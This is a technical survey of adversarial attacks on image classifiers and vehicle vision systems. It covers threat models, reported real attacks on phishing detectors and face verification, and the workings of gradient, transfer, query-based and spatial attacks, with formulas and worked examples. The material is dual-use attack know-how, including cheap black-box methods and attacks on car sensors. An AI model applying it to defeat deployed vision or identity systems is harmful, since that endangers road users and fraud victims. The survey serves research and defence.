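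But knowledge and capability don't always go together. An attacker with a perfect copy of a car's detector can compute every gradient exactly, but without access to the road, the sensor or the data path, their perturbation budget is effectively zero and they cannot change the output of the detector in the car. An attacker can also have capability with little or no knowledge of the model. Someone who puts images online that a company later collects for training can affect the model without ever seeing its weights, and so reaches step 4 on the scale without passing through step 3. Similarly, a vandal can stick tape on a road sign without knowing that neural networks exist.

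An attacker can sometimes use a capability to gain knowledge. With enough queries, an attacker may be able to copy the model. Physical access can also reveal how a model is built. Gupta and Passerone describe a simulation in which researchers recovered a network's complete architecture from the power use of the hardware running it. Gupta and Passerone conclude that such side-channel attacks, though less common, can make a later evasion attack easier. In both cases, the attacker still needs some way to alter the input.

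Vassilev and colleagues avoid the single scale by listing capabilities separately from knowledge. Five of their six items are control of the training data, the model, the test data and the source code, and query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, because it describes an attacker who cannot choose the labels of poisoned examples. The list does not specify how an attacker would reach a sensor. Gupta and Passerone's scheme is more useful for this, because they distinguish physical, remote and privileged access and do not assume that one attacker has all three.

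| | Li and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Gupta and Passerone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 2D and 3D vision models | predictive AI in general, with a separate scheme for generative AI | vision systems in vehicles |
| Where or when | training data, test data, model | training stage, deployment stage | data, model, input |
| Goals | confidentiality, integrity, availability | privacy, integrity, availability | confidentiality, integrity, availability, each affected directly or indirectly |
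| Knowledge | white-, grey- or black-box, closely tied to capability | white-, grey- or black-box, separate from capability | mainly discussed under evasion |
| Capability | one scale with five steps | six separate items | type of access and level of skill or equipment |

Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed to attack a camera as low, since a printed patch in the camera's line of sight may be enough. They rate lidar as medium because the attacker needs a calibrated laser, and radar as medium to high. On this basis, they consider the inputs the most exposed part of a car's vision system. Anyone can get near a car on a public road, while poisoning or corrupting the model generally requires privileged access.

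The "low" rating for cameras fits the equipment more clearly than the expertise. Printing a patch is cheap, but designing one that works on an unknown detector may require a good surrogate model and a lot of testing. However, an attacker can use a patch that someone else designed, and copies are cheap. Gupta and Passerone base their ratings on published demonstrations, not on counts of attacks or measured costs.

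The rating also depends on the vehicle. Recent Teslas have 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar, while Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. A laser attack on lidar is therefore irrelevant to these Teslas. On the Waymo system, it affects one of several types of sensor, and the result depends on how the software combines their data. Research on autonomous systems often leaves out such details, a criticism Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri make of earlier surveys in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*. Of the 237 works in their own review, 79 specifically addressed autonomous systems, and the other 158 came from general computer vision.

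### What real attackers do

Li and colleagues focus on adversarial examples because they consider them a more practical threat than other attacks on machine learning. They argue that the attacker doesn't need the training data, or in the black-box case even the model's architecture, and can attack a model already in use. Such attacks therefore have fewer requirements, but this isn't evidence that anyone carries them out.

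Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of real attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples in the narrow sense or from the use of gradients. They then examined data from a security company whose software uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. The software had been uncertain about thousands of pages in July 2022 and passed them to human analysts. (The researchers' slides give about 9,000 pages, Vassilev and colleagues 4,600.)

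Most of these pages differed from anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers studied 100 that appeared to evade the detector deliberately. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and stretching a company's logo. These methods don't require gradients, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the model beyond a guess that it compares pictures.

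This sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A strong optimised attack might make the detector confidently wrong, as Biggio and colleagues designed their 2013 attack to do, and those pages would never have reached the analysts. The incident database has a similar gap, because it depends on someone noticing an attack and working out its cause. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

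Later sources mostly agree, but add little independent evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for software that detects network intrusions, but relies on Apruzzese as its source. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that crude methods can fool many vision models. That conclusion comes from professional testers, so it doesn't show which methods criminals choose.

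Face verification provides clearer evidence of real attacks. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state agencies. Vassilev and colleagues, who describe the case, say people wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed images and videos of others to claim unemployment benefits. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

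Whether these cases support Li and colleagues' view depends on how "adversarial example" is defined. In the broad sense, a cropped logo and a mask both count because an attacker made them to cause a wrong output, and the cases support the view that changing the input is a practical way to attack a deployed model. In the narrow sense of a small, optimised perturbation, there is no sign in these cases that criminals have adopted the technique. The evidence also can't be used to rank adversarial examples above poisoning or model theft, because Apruzzese and colleagues compared complex evasion with simple evasion.

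Optimised attacks are still feasible against commercial products. Researchers evaded the email filter of the security company Proofpoint by training a surrogate model and applying what they learned to the real system. Vassilev and colleagues, who cite this work, classify it as a demonstration that did not lead to attacks by criminals.

Attackers' limited resources may help explain the gap. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker will choose the method that achieves the goal with the least money and effort, and that counting queries leaves out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A fraudster in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach.

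Apruzzese and colleagues also found that few researchers measure such costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only 3 gave a cost in money, and none included human effort. They recommend that a threat model describe the whole system, including parts that don't use machine learning. For instance, the first layers of Facebook's spam detection block mass attempts, such as repeated queries, before they reach the deep-learning layer. The response is also delayed, so an attacker can't easily tell which change affected the result.

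A defence against limited attackers can therefore be worth having, even if someone with the model's weights could beat it. But attacks can quickly become easier once somebody publishes a working method. A lack of past incidents is weaker reassurance for a car than for a spam filter, because one successful attack on a car could kill someone.

### Three threat models compared

The table applies these parts to three outsiders who have no help from an employee and no access to the system's software. A pattern on a sign can keep working after the attacker leaves, but an attacker who sends light to a lidar has to keep sending it. The stranger at the face check controls almost everything in front of the camera but may get only a few attempts.

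| | Pattern on a road sign | False lidar returns | Stranger at a face-verification check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | hide the sign or alter its label so that the car acts wrongly | create a false object so that the car brakes or swerves | impersonate the account holder |
| Targeted? | either; a missed stop needs no particular wrong label | yes; the object must appear in the car's path | yes; only the claimed identity will do |
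| Property violated | integrity | integrity, and availability if the car cannot continue | integrity, then confidentiality of the account |
| Entry point | scene in front of the camera | light reaching the lidar | camera (presentation attack) or the data path behind it (injection attack) |
| Likely knowledge | a surrogate detector, or tests on a similar car | how the type of sensor works, perhaps a surrogate detector | photographs or videos of the victim, rarely the weights |
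| Can change | the surface of the sign | some of the recorded points | most or all of the face image |
| Cannot control | distance, angle, light and the rest of the scene | other sensors and most of the point cloud | the stored record, the threshold and the liveness check |
| Feedback | the car's behaviour | the car's behaviour | accepted or rejected |
| Main costs | design and testing; brief access to the sign | specialised equipment and skill; presence near the car | collecting images and making a convincing fake; risk of being locked out |

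## How small image perturbations are found, with and without access to the model

Many attacks on image models, including some that work without access to the weights, build on a 2014 method that takes a single step along the gradient.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from a linear model, which multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score. If the attacker adds ηᵢ to each input, the score changes by

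w·η = Σ wᵢηᵢ.

If no input may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The perturbation is then η = ε sign(w). Every term in the sum is positive, so the score rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and the attacker shifts each input by ε = 8/255 (eight steps on the brightness scale) in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 47. The top two logits in the earlier stop-sign example were only 2 apart. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the terms cancel and the score typically shifts by √150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.12 (one standard deviation). Both changes alter every value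 by 8/255, so they have the same size under every norm and differ only in their signs.

A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss is roughly L(x) + δ·∇ₓL, where δ is the change to the image and ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the image. The gradient therefore takes the place of the weights, and FGSM computes

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(F(x), y)).

To make the model predict a particular wrong label t, the attacker uses the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Either version needs only one gradient calculation.

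Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a change that is visible but leaves the digits easy to read. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A neural network got 89.4% wrong and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 97.6%. Training the network on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, which is consistent with the linear argument because random noise seldom points in a harmful direction.

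### Several smaller steps

The gradient at the original image becomes less accurate as the attacker moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(F(xᵗ), y))),

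where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget. Under L-infinity, this just means clipping each value. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, a step that takes it to 0.54 ends at 0.53. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from other points and keep the best result. Li and colleagues print ε in place of α, but a step of that size could use up the whole budget at once.

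Small steps matter most when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner compared three L-infinity attacks on Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They let each attack change the image as much as needed. The table gives each attack's success rate and, in brackets, the average size of its successful changes.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely target |
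|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

A change of 0.004 is about one level on the brightness scale. All three methods could cause an image to be misclassified with a change that small, but a single step almost never produced a chosen class.

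The number of steps also affects how robust a model appears. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. Testing it only with FGSM would have overstated its accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points.

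Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images to check whether it was missing much stronger attacks. The runs ended at different altered images but reached similar losses. They therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, though they accept that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist. PGD can also fail when a defence hides or distorts the gradient, which is one reason later tests such as AutoAttack combine several methods.

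### Searching for the smallest change

PGD needs a budget in advance. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, instead looks for the smallest change r, under L2, that alters the label. For a linear classifier with two classes, which picks the class by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the answer is exact. The shortest route to the boundary runs straight along w, so

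r = −f(x)w / ‖w‖₂².

If f(x) = 2 and w = (3, 4), then r = (−0.24, −0.32), which has length 0.4 and brings the score to exactly 0.

DeepFool treats a neural network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the boundary of this linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to push the image just past the network's actual boundary.

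With several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each alternative class by dividing the gap between its score and the predicted class's score by the length of the difference between the two scores' gradients. Suppose "stop" leads "speed limit" by 2 and "yield" by 3, and the gradient differences have lengths of 4 and 10. The distances are then 0.5 and 0.3, so DeepFool moves towards "yield" even though it has the lowest score.

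On the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 size, compared with 4.7% for FGSM, but DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image and FGSM took 0.08. The size comparison favours DeepFool because FGSM is not designed to minimise L2 size and used one ε for the whole dataset. A fairer comparison is with the original method of Szegedy and colleagues, which solves a series of optimisation problems to find a small L2 change. On one CIFAR-10 network, the two methods found changes of nearly the same size, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds and the older method took more than 50.

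DeepFool does not always find the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack fooled Inception v3 with an average change of 0.32, while DeepFool needed 0.91. Their attack replaces the requirement that the label must change with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, and t is the target class. With κ = 0, f is the difference between the highest logit and the target's logit. If the logits for "stop", "speed limit" and "yield" are 4, 2 and 1 and the target is "speed limit", f is 2. It falls to 0 when the "speed limit" logit equals the highest of the others. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target's logit is κ above every other logit, which changes the image more but makes the model more confident in the wrong class.

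The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the search stays at the original image, and if it is too large, the size of the change has almost no effect on the search. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

They also use a change of variable to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, writing the altered image as x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w, which can take any value. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the image needs no clipping. Li and colleagues give the new variable as arctanh(δ), but this would limit the size of the perturbation, not the brightness of the pixel.

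The choice of f affects the size of the perturbation found. On handwritten digits with random targets, the search always succeeded with either cross-entropy or the gap between logits as f, but the average L2 change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the gap. Carlini and Wagner explain that the gradient of a probability-based loss can be tiny near the original image and hundreds of thousands of times larger near the adversarial one, so no single c suits the whole search.

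The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so while the search reduces the change to one pixel, the change to another can grow, and the search can go back and forth without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a limit τ, and lower τ by 10% whenever all changes fall below it. This attack could give an ImageNet photograph any chosen label by altering only the lowest bit of each colour value. Their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity methods, but none took more than a few minutes per image.

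### Changing a few pixels

An attacker with an L0 budget has to choose which pixels to change as well as how to change them. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) changes pixels two at a time. For each pair, it computes α, the pair's effect on the target class's logit, and β, the pair's combined effect on all the other logits. It then changes the pair with the largest −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0, and repeats until the label changes or it reaches its pixel limit.

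Carlini and Wagner instead start by letting their L2 attack change every pixel. They then restore the pixel that contributed least, measured as the size of its change multiplied by its gradient, and run the attack again without changing that pixel. They repeat this until the attack fails with the remaining pixels. On digit images with randomly chosen target classes, this method changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56.

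JSMA cannot run on ImageNet because, by Carlini and Wagner's count, it would have to examine about 2³⁶ pairs at every step. Their own attack changed an average of 410 pixels (about 0.5% of the image) to reach a random target label, and 48 to reach any wrong label. But an L0 budget does not limit how much each pixel changes, so a few bright or dark dots may be easier to see than a faint pattern over the whole image. Li and colleagues describe a later method, SparseFool, which estimates where the decision boundary lies and moves towards it by changing one input value at a time.

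### One pattern for many images

The attacks so far need a new calculation for every image. In a linear model this would be unnecessary, because ε sign(w) is the best change whatever the image shows. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that deep networks also have a weakness of this kind. They found single, barely visible patterns that make a network mislabel most natural images. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) states the two conditions such a pattern v must meet:

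- ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ, so the pattern is within the budget;
- P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, so it changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of images.

Here k(x) is the model's label for x, and δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. The second condition compares the new label with the model's original label, not the correct one, so a pattern that changes a wrong label to the correct one still counts as successful on that image.

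To build the pattern v, the attacker goes through a set of images and adds the current v to each. If an image's label does not change, the attacker uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would alter it, adds that change to v, and brings v back within the budget. The attacker repeats this until v fools the model on enough of the images.

A small part of the dataset is enough to make a perturbation, as *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes in a survey of attacks. Li and colleagues describe a later method that used only 64 images to make a pattern that fooled a network on 60% of 50,000 images. Other researchers have made patterns without the training data, as well as patterns that push most images towards one chosen label.

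Universal patterns suit an attacker who cannot predict exactly what the camera will record, because the attacker computes them before the image is taken. The same pattern often also works on other networks. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 40% to 60% between models.

### Attacking a surrogate

An attacker without the target's weights can run any of these methods on a surrogate model and submit the altered image to the target. Finding the perturbation this way requires no queries to the target, but it may rely on details specific to the surrogate and fail on the target. Attackers commonly use three techniques to try to prevent this.

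Momentum carries over part of each step's direction to the next. MI-FGSM, a method from 2017, updates a running total g and then the image:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁,  xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁).

Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 over three steps. Without momentum, the pixel's value goes up, down and up again. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, so the value goes up at every step. Momentum therefore makes the attack less likely to follow small irregularities in the surrogate's loss.

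With input transformations, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. The final perturbation has to work on many versions of the image, so it is less specific to one model's response to one version. Li and colleagues report that this improved transfer on ImageNet by about 20%, though it can make the loss less stable during the search. A related method makes the attack work on shifted copies of the image by smoothing the gradient with a small filter, instead of calculating a new gradient for every shift.

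An ensemble attack maximises the combined loss of several surrogates. A change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks for this reason when they made images to test on people.

The choice of surrogate can matter more than any of these refinements. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with images made on the network itself, on a separately trained copy that also had adversarial training, and on a copy trained on ordinary images. The table shows the network's accuracy on these images with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%.

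| Model used to make the attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 56.1% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Copy with adversarial training | 67.0% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Copy trained on ordinary images | 85.6% | 86.0% | not given |

PGD lowered the target's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points when run on the ordinary surrogate and by 23.1 when run on the adversarially trained one. The Carlini-Wagner loss was the strongest of the three when the attacker had access to the target model, but the weakest on the adversarially trained surrogate. A likely reason is that with a low κ, this loss stops moving the image further past the surrogate's boundary once the surrogate's label changes. The target's boundary may be slightly further away. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing transfer with high-κ examples.

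Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that image changes made using adversarially trained surrogates transfer to other models better than those made using standard surrogates. They argue that robustness tests should therefore measure how useful a model is to attackers as well as how well it resists them. Publishing a robust model may give attackers a better surrogate for other people's systems.

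Transfer methods are still difficult to compare. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) says that researchers had no systematic review or standard benchmark for these attacks, and proposes one. In Mądry and colleagues' table, the same attack, target and budget can give an accuracy of 64% or 86% depending only on the surrogate, so comparing success rates from two studies with different surrogates gives little evidence of which method is better.

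### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient. The simplest way is to change one input value by a small amount h in each direction:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 for that input and 0 for all the others. This takes two queries per value, or 301,056 for a full gradient of a 224 by 224 colour image. At one query a second, the attacker would need three and a half days for a single step. ZOO, an attack from 2017, lowers the cost by estimating and updating only a few values at a time.

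Evolution strategies change all the inputs together. The attacker draws n random directions u₁ to uₙ, queries the model a short distance σ along each one and the same distance the opposite way, and computes

ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σ [L(x + σuₖ) − L(x − σuₖ)]uₖ.

A direction that raises the loss a lot gets a large positive weight, and one that lowers it gets a negative weight. The average of the weighted directions approximates the gradient, but very roughly when there are few queries. In the linear example at the start of this section, 100 random directions require 200 queries. A full step of 8/255 along the signs of the resulting estimate would raise the score by about 1 on average. The exact gradient gives 47 and random signs typically give 0.12, so the change from the estimate is about eight times as large as the one from random signs.

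Square Attack doesn't use the model's gradient. It picks a random square in the image, changes each colour in the square to the upper or lower limit of the budget, and sends the result to the model. If the scores move toward the attacker's goal, it keeps the change; otherwise it tries another square. The squares shrink as the attack progresses.

This simple search works well for two reasons. It makes every change to a value as large as the budget allows, as the best attack on a linear model does. It also changes pixels in solid squares, which affect image networks more than scattered dots of the same strength because the networks' early layers combine neighbouring pixels. A defence that only hides the gradient does not stop the search, because the search never calculates a gradient.

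According to the NIST taxonomy, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is less than 1% of the queries needed to estimate one complete gradient by finite differences. So few can be enough because the attack only has to get enough of the gradient's signs right to move the image across the decision boundary.

### Using only the label

When the model returns only its top label, most small changes to an image don't change the output. The attacker can learn something only near a decision boundary, where a small change may alter the label. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already labels differently from the original, and move it towards the original. For a targeted attack, the starting image could be a real photograph of the target class.

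Boundary Attack was the first well-known method of this kind. At each step, it moves the image a short distance in a random direction and then slightly closer to the original. It keeps the new image if the model still mislabels it. The result is a random walk along the decision boundary, which becomes slow once the model labels most of the new images correctly.

HopSkipJump uses the labels more efficiently by repeating three operations:

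1. It finds the boundary by binary search on the line between the original and the current adversarial image. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line.
2. It queries random points around that position and gives each direction a value of +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The average of the directions, weighted by these values, points roughly away from the boundary on the wrong side.
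3. It takes a step in that direction to make room for another move towards the original.

Each answer in the second operation provides at most one bit, so the estimate needs many queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) describes several attempts to reduce the number. One, QEBA, searches only a limited set of changes, such as smooth patterns. Describing the change with a 56 by 56 grid of colour values instead of a 224 by 224 grid reduces the number of unknowns from 150,528 to 9,408. This helps only if some effective adversarial change is smooth enough for the smaller grid. Another, CGBA, uses the estimated direction of the boundary to choose a flat slice through the space of images, then searches along the boundary within that slice. The paper describes CGBA and its targeted version, CGBA-H, as the state of the art among label-only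 attacks.

The success rate of these methods depends on how many queries the attacker may make and how far the final image may be from the original. The attacker has a wrongly labelled image from the first step, but it may look nothing like the original. Suppose an attack reduces the L2 distance to 10 after 1,000 queries and to 3 after 10,000. If the distance limit is 5, the attack fails with 1,000 queries but succeeds with 10,000. A reported success rate of 90% therefore means little unless the report also states both limits.

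Some recent methods combine queries with transfer. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted label-only attack, cites a method that uses surrogate models to guide the search. An attacker can use a surrogate's gradient to choose promising directions, then use the target's labels to see which ones work.

### Why one example fools several models

Transfer suggests that networks share flaws rather than each having its own random ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by averaging the outputs of twelve networks, which should cancel out individual flaws. The combined model misclassified 91.1% of images perturbed to fool all twelve networks together and 87.9% of images perturbed to fool only one.

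Their explanation begins with linear models, where any direction that broadly agrees with the gradient will work if ε is large enough, so the attacker doesn't have to find the exact worst one. If two networks learn similar weights because they learn the same task, a harmful direction for one is probably harmful for the other.

In the earlier linear example, an attack can transfer between models whose weights agree only slightly. Suppose the weights of a surrogate and a target have the same sign for 55% of the inputs and opposite signs for the other 45%. The attack made on the surrogate then shifts the target's score by 4.7, which is 10% of the maximum and almost 40 times the effect of random signs.

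Goodfellow and colleagues also predicted that different models would tend to give the same wrong label. They attacked a deep network and found that, when both it and a linear classifier got an image wrong, the two gave the same label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which responds mainly to inputs close to certain reference points and is much less linear. Guessing among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%. Linearity therefore seems to account for part of the match, though Goodfellow and colleagues say it does not explain every error that transfers.

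Later evidence challenges the assumption that networks are linear near an image. Many networks are made of a huge number of linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated where a line through an image crosses from one piece to another. The FGSM direction tended to cross more pieces than a random direction, which contradicts the idea that the attack stays within one piece.

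However, Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because a path may cross many pieces with similar slopes. The linear account therefore works better as a short-distance approximation than as a literal description of the network. Mądry and colleagues found that it becomes less accurate at larger perturbation limits, where some successful perturbations point against the gradient at the original image.

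The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why separately trained models respond to the same ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the changes contain real information about the label. They define a feature as a function f(x) that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, the feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst change the budget allows, and non-robust otherwise. A faint texture that appears slightly more often in photographs of cats could be useful but non-robust, because an attacker can add or remove it without people noticing.

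The main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain such features. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a network gave it a different label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and stored the altered image with that new label. To a person, almost all of the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. They then trained a new network from scratch on this dataset and tested the network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

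The second network classified ordinary images far better than chance, so the adversarial changes it learned from did not just reflect meaningless flaws in the first network. In one version of the experiment, the new labels were random, so only the small changes connected the images to their labels. In another, every dog was relabelled as a cat, and every other class was relabelled in a similarly fixed way. Relying on the visible content would then have consistently given the wrong answer, but the network still learned to recognise many ordinary images correctly.

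In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features by using an adversarially trained network to build training images that kept only the features this network relied on. A standard network trained on these images became fairly accurate and moderately robust without adversarial training. This suggests that part of the vulnerability comes from the data and not only from the network's design or the way it learns.

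If networks trained on similar data pick up the same non-robust features, an attack that exploits those features in one network should also affect the others. Ilyas and colleagues supported this idea by showing that network designs that learned more from the mislabelled dataset were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples transferred from the network used to create it.

The experiments show that enough adversarial changes contain useful features for a new network to learn from them, but not that every change does. It is unclear how foreign these features are to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features depend on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and uses this connection to make targeted examples that transfer well. Elsayed and colleagues found small effects on human choices, which also suggest some overlap with the features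 people use.

Adversarial examples sometimes transfer better in one direction than the other, which is harder to explain. Goodfellow and colleagues exchanged adversarial digits between a standard network and an adversarially trained one. Examples made on the standard network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained network, while those made on the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% on the standard one. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on fragile features, so an attack that changes only those features has little effect on it. An attack on the adversarially trained network would have to change more robust features, which the standard network also uses.

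This reason does not apply to two standard networks trained on the same data. In the linear example, the share of matching signs is the same whichever model the attacker starts from. But if the correct label leads by 3 in one model and by 10 in the other, a shift of 4.7 fools only the first. Similar boundaries and shared features make transfer likely, but how many examples succeed also depends on how far each image lies from the target's boundary. An attacker without access to the target cannot measure that distance.

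## Changes of shape, colour and content that keep an image's meaning

The attacks described so far add a perturbation to an image's pixel values and limit its size with a norm. An attacker who only has to preserve what the image shows can also rotate it, bend it, recolour it or have a generative model redraw it. The attacker chooses the settings p of some transformation T to

maximise L(F(T(x; p)), y), subject to a limit on p or on how different T(x; p) looks from x.

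The limit might be an angle or a distance between colours. Li and colleagues note that some attacks have no distance limit at all.

Pixel norms are a poor measure of these changes. As the earlier example of black and white stripes showed, even a one-pixel shift can count as a very large change, and how large depends on the texture. For example, if neighbouring values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph of gravel typically differ by 0.2, shifting it one pixel to the right changes nearly all of its 150,528 values by about that much. The gravel looks the same, but the L2 distance is about 0.2 × √150,528, or 78. This is more than six times the largest L2 distance that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows, and four times the distance at which Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple. In a photograph of clear sky, where neighbouring values differ by 0.005, the same shift has an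 L2 distance of only 1.9.

### Rotating and shifting the whole image

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied an attack with only three settings: an angle θ and a shift (δu, δv). It moves the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,  v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

The researchers allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of roughly 10% of the image's width or height. With so few settings, they could test a grid of 775 combinations on every image. The table compares a classifier's accuracy under this search with its accuracy under searches that need less computation.

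| Images | Unaltered | One random choice | Worst of 10 random choices | Gradient search, 200 steps | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses were a stronger attack than 200 gradient steps. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so a gradient search tends to stop at a low peak near its starting point. A defender who tests only with gradients would therefore overestimate the model's robustness. Random guessing requires very few queries and no access to the model's weights, so it is one of the easiest attacks to run on a classifier.

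Rotation caused errors even when no part of the image was lost. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing the images on a larger black background, so that rotation could not push part of an object out of the frame. Accuracy on ImageNet still fell from 73.6% to 15.4%.

### Bending part of the image

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced stAdv, an attack that can move each pixel separately. A flow field f gives each pixel i in the new image a displacement (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ) to the point in the original image where it gets its colour. If that point falls between pixels, the attack takes a weighted average of the nearest four. For example, a pixel that samples 0.3 of a pixel to the right gets 70% of its own original value and 30% of its neighbour's. This averaging gives the loss a gradient with respect to the flow.

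The attack looks for the flow that minimises

L_adv(x, f) + τL_flow(f).

The first term is the logit gap from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which pushes the label towards the target. The second is a smoothness penalty, summed over every pixel p and its neighbours q:

L_flow = Σₚ Σ_q √((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²).

Two neighbouring pixels that both move one pixel to the right add nothing to the penalty, but if one moves a pixel right and the other a pixel left, the pair adds 2. The constant τ, 0.05 in the main experiments, sets the penalty's weight.

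The attack produced its chosen label on at least 99.9% of digits and 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images. The largest movements tended to be at the edges of objects. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people an altered photograph beside its original for two seconds and asked which was more realistic. They picked the altered one 47.0% of the time, plus or minus about two percentage points; 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference. This is strong evidence that the images look real, but the participants did not say what the images showed. The evidence that people would still give the images their original labels is mainly the published examples.

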